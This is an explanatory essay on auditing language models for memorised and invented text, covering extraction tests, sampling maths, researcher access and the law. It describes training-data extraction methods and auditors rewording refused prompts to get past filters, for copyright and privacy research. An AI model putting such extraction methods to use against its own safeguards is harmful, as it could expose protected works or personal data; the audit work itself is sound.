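# Auditing generative models for memorised and invented output, and the access it requires

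## How generative models recall and invent text, and why inspection does not show it

A generative model is a statistical model that produces material of the same kind as its training examples, such as text or images. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text. Developers train them on very large collections of books, web pages, news articles and computer code, and the models can then answer questions, summarise documents and write prose. They also have two failings that concern publishers, courts and regulators. They sometimes reproduce passages of their training data almost word for word, which raises copyright and privacy problems, and they sometimes produce false statements that nothing in the training data supports, such as a quotation from an article that nobody wrote. Auditing a model for memorised and invented output means finding out how often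 it does either, and with which texts or facts.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. Training usually begins with random weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. It repeats this across all the training text. The weights then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further.

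Given a prompt, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate piece of software, the decoding procedure, picks one token, adds it to the prompt and runs the network again. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, illustrate this with the words "once upon a". After training on many fairy tales, a model might give "time" a probability of 95 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent would be spread over the rest of the vocabulary, with a little going to "midnight" because Poe's "The Raven" opens with "Once upon a midnight dreary".

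Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same text every time, though differences in hardware or numerical precision can change the choice between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. Most products instead draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts these probabilities without changing the model's weights. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose "time" starts with a probability of 95 per cent and "midnight" with 1 per cent. The odds in favour of "time" are 95 to 1 at T = 1, about 10 to 1 at T = 2, and about 9,000 to 1 at T = 0.5.

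The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Small differences in token probability compound over a passage. If every token in a fifty-token passage has a probability of 0.99, sampling at T = 1 yields the complete passage about 60 per cent of the time. If each has a probability of 0.9, it does so about once in two hundred attempts. Any claim about what a model outputs is therefore a claim about frequency. Cooper and Grimmelmann say the useful question is what fraction of the outputs to a given prompt have the property of interest.

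### Base models, assistants and products

Training on next-token prediction alone yields a base model, which only continues text. It can follow the first half of a news article with something like a second half, but it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant model by training it further on conversations and human preferences until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Some models fall between the two types. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out that Meta's Llama 2 70B is a base model, whereas Llama 3.1 70B had some further training but is still not a chatbot. Meta offers separate "Instruct" versions for chat.

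Someone who opens ChatGPT or Claude in a browser is using a deployed system, which combines an assistant model with hidden instructions, filters, settings that the company chooses, and often a search tool. Each part can change the output. A filter may reject a request for song lyrics before the model receives it, or hold back an answer that matches a protected text. A search tool may fetch a web page and put its contents into the prompt, where the model can copy from them. An auditor who sees a chat product refuse to quote a book therefore learns something about the product, but very little about whether the model has memorised the passage in its weights.

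### Why the weights file does not answer the question

Suppose an auditor has downloaded the weights of an open model and wants to know whether the model contains a certain novel. Searching the file for the novel's first sentence will find nothing. Cooper and Grimmelmann show that the file being made of numbers is not enough to explain this, since a JPEG is also made of numbers and nobody doubts that it contains a picture.

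A standard procedure turns a JPEG back into one particular picture with no further information from the user, but no such procedure exists for a model. A disk full of JPEGs also has an index giving the location of each one. An index for a model would have no locations to point to, because each training example can shift every weight and each output can depend on every weight. Cooper and Grimmelmann imagine an image model that can reproduce the first panel of an early Scrooge McDuck comic. There may be no "Scrooge McDuck" weight in it, and the weights that together produce the panel also help to produce countless other pictures.

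According to Lemley and Cooper, even the people who build models typically do not know precisely what a model has retained or where. Research on the inside of networks has made some progress, but it is still far from letting anyone look up a book in a model. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes the memorisation of a paragraph as spread over many triggers and entangled with general language ability. Yet Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, removed memorised sequences from Pythia, a family of open research models, by intervening on a small set of influential weights.

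Lawyers disagree about how to describe memorisation. In Stanford Law School's *AI's Memorization Crisis*, Lemley is unsure whether a model "contains" a copy of a book or holds instructions for making one on request. The distinction could matter a great deal in court. It matters less to an auditor, who in either case has to test whether the model outputs the passage.

### What counts as memorised, and what counts as invented

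Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their definitions for lawyers, and auditors can use them unchanged. A model has *memorised* a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of that piece. A near-exact copy may contain small differences. In an example from the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, GPT-4 output several paragraphs of an article about taxi drivers, with "its yellow cabs" where the newspaper had printed "its signature yellow cabs".

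*Regurgitation* is the output of such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it. *Extraction* is regurgitation that a user deliberately prompts. Usage varies between papers, and Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" only for the unintended kind. Memorisation is a property of the weights. It arises during training, before anyone types a prompt, and filtering the answers does not remove it. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, whose database holds complete scans even though the site permanently withholds one page in ten and one snippet on each remaining page.

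The economist Tyler Cowen has mocked the idea that getting a text out of a model shows that the text was in it. He wrote that with a precise enough "prompt", one could read the day's lead article off the length of a toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the toothpick contributes nothing, because all the information is in the prompt and the same trick would produce any text. A model yields only some texts, and in the *Times* examples it supplied words that the prompt did not contain. This seems right, and it means auditors have to separate what the model added from what they supplied in the prompt.

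Much of what a model learns is generalisation rather than memorisation. An image generator asked for Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford combined features from many pictures into a scene that no training image showed. A text model also generalises when it states a well-known fact in a sentence that matches none of its sources.

False answers need their own terms because writers apply "hallucination" to almost any kind of error, including factual mistakes, summaries that depart from their source, faulty reasoning and even hesitant guesses. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined text-based papers with the word in their titles from five major venues and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error.

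Kim and colleagues propose a stricter scheme, in which *confabulation* means a confident wrong answer that stays wrong however the tester rewords the question or changes the decoding settings. The word is a clinical term for the false accounts that some patients give to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. If some rewording produces the right answer, Kim and colleagues call the error a *semantic illusion*, because the model contained the knowledge but failed to apply it. The name comes from a trick question. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah. An error belongs to neither group if no version of the question produces the right answer but the model expresses doubt in response to at least one.

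Nobody can observe from outside that a model lacks knowledge. Whether an error is labelled a confabulation depends on which rewordings the tester happened to try. One more attempt can change the label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the measured confabulation rate as an upper limit on how much knowledge is out of reach.

### Why one answer does not settle it

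Suppose a user asks a chat product for a sentence from a newspaper report published some years ago, with the author's name and the date, and it returns a sentence in quotation marks, a name and a date. The model may have recalled the sentence because training made the article's wording by far the most likely continuation. The product may instead have run a web search and copied the sentence from the page it found, in which case the answer is no evidence about the weights. Or the model may have learned only the general patterns of newspaper prose and bylines, and decoding assembled a quotation nobody wrote. How often a fact appeared in training affects how likely this is. An answer can also combine recall and invention, as when a genuine sentence is given the wrong date.

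Recalled, generalised and invented answers look the same on the page. In each case, the model computes probabilities and the decoding procedure picks a token, and nothing in that step marks the token as copied or made up. Kim and colleagues observe that current models are fluent by default, so a plausible-sounding answer could be any of the three.

Lemley and Cooper prompted Llama 3.1 70B with a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book, with a 99.2 per cent match to the original. When they tried a similar procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data, the model produced new prose in a suitably hard-boiled voice. It used the names James Stark and Sandman Slim although the prompt contained neither, so training had evidently left some trace of the novel. A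 reader who had neither book to compare could not have told which output was the genuine text.

The *Sandman Slim* result shows only that these prompts did not produce the novel's wording, which may still be in the weights. Repeating the prompts can change such a result. Lemley and Cooper report that, for many works, one verbatim extraction of fifty tokens might come with hundreds of outputs that are not verbatim.

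Even an exact reproduction does not prove that a model memorised the text. ChatGPT will repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* if the user includes it in the prompt, but it only has to copy the prompt to do so. Cooper and Grimmelmann had it repeat a parody they had written, about the recipes of the Starlight Diner, in the same way. Short passages can cause a less obvious error, because a capable model can often complete a common phrase that was not in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They gave the model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54 per cent of passages from its training data, and about a quarter as often for comparable passages from outside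 them. Roughly 24 per cent of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

For these reasons auditors ask many times and check the answers against something outside the model. They repeat a prompt to see how often a passage appears, and reword it to see whether an error persists. Kim and colleagues found that their labels settle after about ten paraphrases. The outside reference might be the original work, an independent record of the facts, or a set of similar texts that the model cannot have memorised. For the newspaper quotation, the auditor would switch off the search tool if the product allows it, word the request in many different ways, and look for the sentence in the newspaper's archive. If the sentence keeps coming back word for word without appearing in the prompt, and the same procedure fails on comparable articles published after the training data end, recall is the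 likely explanation. If the archive has no such article and no rewording leads to a real one, the quotation is probably invented.

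## Getting access and the conditions attached to it

Anyone with a credit card can query most large commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts and collect the answers. An auditor can test for regurgitation this way without the company's permission. Auditors usually need the company's consent to get token probabilities, base models, unfiltered versions of a product or training data, and if the company refuses, only a regulator or a judge can overrule it.

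### What outsiders can get

An ordinary API account lets a researcher automate sampling and gives some control over settings such as temperature. The researcher pays for each query and often cannot tell exactly what produced the answer. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a survey supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) found that most developers disclosed too little about model versions and the filters added to them for others to repeat an experiment. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that an outsider can hardly tell whether a refusal came from a filter, the model or the interface.

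Harrington and Vermeulen looked at the researcher programmes of OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection, mostly in March and April 2024, with an update that August. Some developers subsidised API use, and some invited outsiders to test models before release, mainly for risks the company already cared about. Researchers often could not get access to base models or to the filters as separate components. No developer shared information about usage trends, and the leading ones withheld their training data. Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in March 2024 and credited OpenAI, Meta and Cohere with full researcher programmes and Anthropic with a partial one. They found none at Google, Inflection or Midjourney. Applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing back, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped.

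By 2026, a few specialist evaluators had the deepest access, under negotiated agreements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot early that year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working text a model produces before its answer. In October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

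Most negotiated tests are narrower. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, with the model's reasoning visible. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR's work for these companies concerns misalignment and the automation of AI research. A newspaper that wants to know whether a model has memorised its archive could seek a similar agreement, but these agreements are voluntary and do not entitle it to one.

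Researchers who cannot get access to a closed model often turn to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Lemley and Cooper needed no special permission from Meta to prompt Llama for *Harry Potter*. However, researchers cannot assume that their result holds for ChatGPT or Claude, which had different training data and further training. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed AI researchers and reviewed published papers, and found that limited access had led researchers to drop some projects, including work on behaviour that only the most capable models show. Open-weight models are excellent for developing a test and finding its error rate, but they cannot stand in for the product a newspaper or regulator is worried about.

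Litigants can ask a court to compel access, which is how the news publishers suing OpenAI obtained an inspection room. This option is not available to anyone without a legal claim.

### Terms of service and the safe-harbour proposal

An attempt to extract memorised text can look just like the conduct a company's terms forbid. The auditor sends thousands of odd prompts, rewords those the model declines and tries to get past the filters. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of the leading developers prohibited jailbreaking (writing prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other ways of bypassing protections. A company could close the auditor's account, often without giving reasons or hearing an appeal, and could in principle sue. Losing the account would also end any other research that depends on it.

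Longpre and colleagues cite Gary Marcus and Reid Southen as an example of people suspended without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. The two had been testing for memorisation by getting the image generator Midjourney to produce near-copies of film frames. Most of the damage is harder to see. Drawing on informal discussions with others in the field, Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who wait for somebody else to go first, choose tamer problems, or show their findings only to close contacts.

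The proposed remedy has two parts. A *legal safe harbour* is a company's promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its published rules for reporting flaws. A *technical safe harbour* protects the researcher's account from moderation and suspension. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is of little use to someone whose account the company has closed. To keep abusers from claiming this protection, companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts qualify. Failing that, companies could at least offer suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

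OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "academic research related to model safety". Longpre and colleagues gave Anthropic, Meta and Cohere partial credit as well, but some of the protections they counted covered only security research and applied at the company's sole discretion. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

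Even OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about whether testing a model for memorised novels counts as "model safety". A privacy researcher extracting phone numbers could probably argue that their work qualifies. A publishers' association gathering evidence for a licensing dispute would have a harder time, and may not count as "academic" either. It would be unwise to rely on that phrase for a large extraction run without first getting the company's written agreement.

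Researchers also sought an exemption from Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions every three years, and in the 2024 round proponents asked for one covering "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the request expressly included research on outputs that infringe copyright, so it would have covered much of the testing described here.

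Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the exemption. She accepted that the trustworthiness of AI matters, but found that the harms came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201, and thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, disagreed. The Librarian sided with Perlmutter (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024). Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told reporters that the decision was not a judgment on the proposed research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

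Perlmutter's reasoning is hard to fault on the point that matters most to auditors, which is that an exemption from section 1201 would have removed one possible legal claim but would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account. The refusal did not make the research illegal, but it left researchers with only the protection that companies chose to give. Security researchers are better off because the US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. However, its definition concerns security flaws, and it is not clear that a memorised novel counts as one.

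### What European and American law adds

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission powers of access to general-purpose models but gives none to researchers at large. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation on training and testing for the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Article 91 lets the Commission demand that documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. If the information is insufficient, or if there are systemic risks to investigate, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The Commission can then require access through an API or other technical means, including source code, though the article does not mention model weights.

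The developers' duties applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The public summary of training content can help independent researchers choose which works to test for, although it will rarely settle whether a particular book was included. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf, so a few researchers could work under its powers. Harrington and Vermeulen complained in 2024 that the Act required testing without setting minimum conditions for outside scrutiny. The complaint still seems fair for anyone the Commission has not appointed.

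A second European law, the Digital Services Act, does let researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. Harrington and Vermeulen thought the law could cover models built into those platforms' products. The organisations AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics tested this idea by asking Microsoft for data on public use of its Copilot assistant. Such data might show how often people ask for newspaper articles, but not what the model has memorised.

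In the United States, federal arrangements for outside access have been mostly voluntary. In July 2023, many leading companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. More than a year later, Stanford HAI called the results "uneven". Anthropic and other companies have since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators, though a pledge like this leaves each company free to choose its auditor.

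### Why companies refuse, and which remedies help

Developers give four main reasons for denying auditors access: user privacy, trade secrets, theft of the weights, and misuse. Each is sometimes a genuine concern, but each applies to particular kinds of access, and most published tests of memorisation need only a few of those kinds.

Usage logs contain people's conversations, so privacy is a serious objection to handing them over. This objection has little bearing on a test in which the auditor writes every prompt. The logs matter when the auditor wants to know how often ordinary users receive memorised text, and there the company could run the search itself. The auditor would supply the protected passages, and the company would return only the number of matching answers. The auditor would then have to trust that the company had searched all the logs properly. One check is to have collaborators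 obtain some matching answers through ordinary accounts beforehand, without telling the company which ones, and see whether the count includes them. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest that users donate their own conversations instead. Because volunteers are not a random sample, donations can prove that regurgitation happens but are poor evidence of how often.

The risk of theft is a good reason not to send an auditor a copy of a model's weights, because evaluators are attractive targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and had probed its public systems in May, including trying to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, and called both incidents near-misses. It also limits what its own staff know. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels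 of confidentiality, with codenames for unreleased models at the most restricted end.

A secure remote environment deals with most of this risk. The weights stay on machines that the company or a trusted third party controls, the auditor sends in a program, and only the results come out. A program that tests for memorisation could be quite small, since it only has to compute the probability the model gives to each passage on a list. The auditor needs to see enough of the set-up to be confident that the program ran on the right model. The company will be able to watch the test as it happens.

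Trade secrets are harder to accommodate, because the secret may be the evidence. A full list of training data would reveal a good deal to competitors. However, an auditor with one archive to check only needs to know whether its articles were in the data and how many times, and the company can run that query without disclosing anything else. Commercial secrecy is seldom the only motive for withholding data, though. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers withheld training data because of legal and reputational risks as well as competition. A confidentiality agreement protects a secret from rivals, but does not help a company that fears the answer will help someone sue it. Secure rooms do not remove that fear either, so a regulator or a court becomes necessary.

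The argument from misuse is strongest against lifting all the safeguards for anyone who asks. Shevlane's *structured access*, which Bucknall and Trager develop, is meant to address this problem by letting users work with a system under controls that prevent them from using it harmfully or copying it to escape those controls. Bucknall and Trager propose a "research API" that would give trusted researchers token probabilities, stable versions, fuller information about each model, the means to train it further, and families of related models. A company could offer these in tiers. An auditor of memorisation could work well with token probabilities and a base model, without the features most useful for removing safeguards. Such an auditor could still misuse access to extract books or personal data. Personal data is the larger worry, because there are easier ways to get a free copy of a bestseller,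 and an agreement can limit the tests to people who have consented.

All of these remedies require someone to decide who counts as a researcher. If the company decides, it can favour the applicants least likely to embarrass it. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend an independent intermediary, and Longpre and colleagues' idea of delegating the choice to universities or nonprofits would serve a similar purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen also point out that EU law defines researchers strictly, tying the status to bodies whose main purpose is research or teaching, which can shut out groups that also campaign. Authors' societies and newspapers might therefore fail the vetting, even though they hold the original works and have the strongest motive to check the output.

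### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

The best recent example of how far confidential access can go is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, although it did not concern memorisation. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked for eleven weeks and held some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and that it got more access than it expected even though Anthropic could decline individual requests.

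In a risk report published in August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Access let METR read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Readers of the public report could not have learned how close Anthropic's own estimate was to two.

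METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help other developers speed up. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether the findings depended on the missing material. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

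A reader can therefore see where the gaps are but cannot check the reasoning across them. METR acknowledged, as quoted by Brinsa, that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for the full text. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping material from publication but did not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

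Whatever the committee receives, Byrne's point seems logically right to me that a reason for not publishing something is not by itself a reason for withholding it from everyone.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) had raised a broader objection that September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that the science of AI risk is too young for auditors to simply verify companies' claims, and that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment.

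This is less of a problem for audits of memorisation, because their central evidence is a prompt, an output and an original text, which an auditor can print side by side without revealing how the company trained the model. Copyright or privacy may limit how much of the passage the auditor can print, but a competitor would learn nothing from match lengths and success rates. The reason Anthropic gave METR would therefore not justify redacting them.

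### What to settle before testing starts

An access agreement should identify the exact model version and the hidden instructions, filters, search tools and settings around it. The company should keep these fixed during the audit or report each change with its date. It should also keep that version available for some time after publication so that others can repeat the test. Without this term, the company can respond to an unfavourable finding by pointing out that the tested model no longer exists.

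An auditor needs enough queries to detect rare output. If a passage appears in full about once in two hundred attempts, an auditor needs roughly 580 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. A thousand such passages would take 580,000 queries. Completing them in ten days, the length of METR's access to Mythos 5.1, would require about forty queries a minute, day and night. If the interface returns the probabilities of a passage the auditor supplies, the auditor needs only about one query per passage. Tests for invented answers also require extra queries for rewording, around ten paraphrases per question if the auditor follows Kim and colleagues. The agreement should state the rate limit, who pays, and that automated safeguards will not suspend the account for activity it allows.

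Both sides should keep logs. The auditor needs a record of every prompt and full answer, with the time, settings and version. This record should include attempts that produced nothing, because a success rate is meaningless without them. The company's logs can confirm which filters acted, but they also show the company which passages the auditor is testing, and an engineer could block those passages before the audit ends. The agreement should therefore restrict who may read the logs and forbid the company to train on the test material or write filters for it while testing continues.

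METR worked with Anthropic under several different publication terms in 2026. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, but METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August risk report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any passage. Anthropic did neither, but readers know this only because the review includes a statement about it. The November terms were better because METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether they mattered to its findings. An auditor of memorisation should ask for at least that much, with no veto, and should list in advance what the company may never redact: the method, the number of attempts, the success rates and the failures.

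The disclosure period is the time between reporting a finding to the company and publishing it. Longpre and colleagues found no settled practice on whether or when AI researchers should notify companies of their findings. Ninety days is common in software security, and that period makes sense where an extraction method exposes personal data that the company can protect in the meantime. The period should end on a fixed date whether or not the company has responded. The company may have added a filter by then, so the auditor should have the right to run the test again and publish both results.

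## Measuring memorisation when the weights are available

An auditor who has downloaded an open-weight model has no filters to get past. The model does not change from day to day, and the auditor can choose the decoding procedure and read the probability of any token. Researchers usually use base models for this work because the standard test requires the model to continue a text rather than reply to it.

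### The fifty-token test

The standard method goes by the name *discoverable extraction*. The auditor starts from a text that was, or probably was, in the training data, and then takes these steps:

1. Cut out a passage of 100 tokens, some 75 words of English.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens, the *prefix*, as its whole prompt.
3. Generate 50 more tokens with greedy decoding.
4. Compare them with the real last 50 tokens, the *suffix*. The passage counts as extracted only if all fifty agree.

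The prefix and suffix can each be longer or shorter, but *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes fifty tokens as the shortest output that the field tends to accept as evidence. Shorter suffixes produce too many false positives. With ten-token suffixes, about 24 per cent of the apparent extractions from OLMo 2 32B were false. With fifty-token suffixes, the model completed 0.74 per cent of the training passages, and the false-positive rate was 0.04 per cent. That rate came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data after all.

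Passing this test is strong evidence of memorisation, but failing it is only weak evidence that the model has not memorised the passage. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B (12B means 12 billion weights). For the first 36 tokens of the suffix, the correct token was also the most likely one. The 37th correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token instead, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Yet sampling from the same model would have produced the complete suffix 16.2 per cent of the time. The exact-match rule also misses memorised passages when the output differs from the original by a single comma.

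Researchers can fix either weakness or both, which gives four versions of the test.

| Version | What the auditor records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, verbatim | Whether the greedy continuation equals the suffix | Suffixes that sampling would often produce, and copies with small changes |
| Greedy, near-verbatim | Whether the greedy continuation is within a few edits of the suffix | Copies that only sampling would produce, and how often any copy appears |
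| Probabilistic, verbatim | The probability of generating the exact suffix | Copies with small changes |
| Probabilistic, near-verbatim | The total probability of all continuations within a few edits | Some of the near-copies, because there are too many to list |

The usual measure of edits is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. It can be computed over characters or tokens; the figures below use tokens.

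### From yes or no to a probability

The probability of a suffix is the product of its fifty token probabilities, and the auditor can compute it without generating anything. Generation is slow because the network has to run again for each new token. Here the auditor already has the whole passage, so the network can process all 100 tokens in a single pass, as it does during training, and compute next-token probabilities at every position. The auditor then multiplies the probabilities of the actual tokens at positions 51 to 100. (Programs add the logarithms instead, because a long product of small numbers can become too small for a computer to store accurately.) Researchers call this technique *teacher forcing*. They mostly apply it to top-40 sampling, which drops all but the forty most likely tokens at each step and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

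If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To make that chance at least $q$, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts. The average wait for the first success is $1/p$ attempts. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B, and the observed success rates agreed with it.

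In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B the first part of the sentence from *The Great Gatsby* that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". The greedy continuation matched Fitzgerald's text except that it ended with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so the standard test would record a failure. The exact suffix had a probability of 0.1431, so someone sampling from the model would need about seven attempts on average to get it, and 20 for a 95 per cent chance. For a suffix with a probability of 0.002, those figures would be 500 and about 1,500.

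The version with the ellipsis had a probability of 0.1477, and another version, two edits away from the original, had 0.0671. One attempt cannot produce two different continuations, so the probabilities add:

$$0.1431 + 0.1477 + 0.0671 = 0.3579$$

Other near-copies exist, so the chance of getting a near-copy in one attempt is at least 0.358. At that rate, seven attempts are enough for a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one.

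The amount of memorised text that greedy decoding misses depends on how many sampling attempts an auditor allows. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in Pythia's training data. The greedy test extracted 1.3 per cent of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07 per cent from Pythia 12B. With enough sampling, the figures rose to 9.04 and 16.07 per cent. But the greedy rate overstates what a user with few attempts could extract. If a passage counts only when sampling has at least an even chance of producing it, Pythia 2.8B needs more than 17 attempts per passage to match the greedy rate.

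Greedy decoding can also rank two models wrongly. Pythia 1B and GPT-Neo 1.3B are similar in size and were trained on the same collection. Pythia had the higher greedy rate, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts. As a check, Hayes and colleagues ran the test on emails from a spam collection that Pythia 2.8B had not seen. With 500,000 attempts per passage, 0.3 per cent of the spam passages had a 90 per cent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 per cent of the Enron passages.

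### Adding up the near-copies

It is easy to add up the probabilities of three near-copies, but no auditor could list every possible near-copy. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a given fifty-token suffix in at most two places. Nearly all of these are nonsense that the model would never produce. Sampling from the model avoids the need for a list but can take many attempts. If near-copies have a total probability of 0.01, it takes about 300 attempts to be 95 per cent sure of seeing even one. A reliable estimate of a total near 0.001 takes about 100,000 attempts for each passage.

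*Decoding-constrained beam search*, the method Cooper and colleagues propose in the paper with the *Gatsby* example, follows only the most likely paths. The program keeps 20 partial continuations at a time. It extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. At the fiftieth token it keeps all 800, discards those more than five edits from the real suffix, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. This takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary samples. Each probability is exact, but the search doesn't find every near-copy, so the sum is a lower bound on the probability of generating one. For the *Gatsby* sentence the sum was 0.716, five times the probability of the exact suffix, and three attempts would give a better than 95 per cent chance of a near-copy.

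The shortcut works because the model assigns high probability to most tokens in memorised text. A fifty-token continuation with a probability above 0.001 has a geometric mean token probability of at least 0.87, and at most nine of its tokens can differ from the model's top-ranked token. Such a continuation will usually stay among the leading candidates throughout the search, but the program can still drop it, in which case the method misses it.

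On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the four versions of the test gave these rates:

| | Greedy | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Copies within five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The rates for Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed close to zero. Allowing near-copies made a much larger difference for *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 70B, adding 1,606 passages to those already extractable. In 1,289 of these, the exact suffix could not have appeared because top-40 sampling excluded at least one of its tokens. Allowing near-copies added only 76 passages for the 7B model, so exact matching undercounts more in the larger model.

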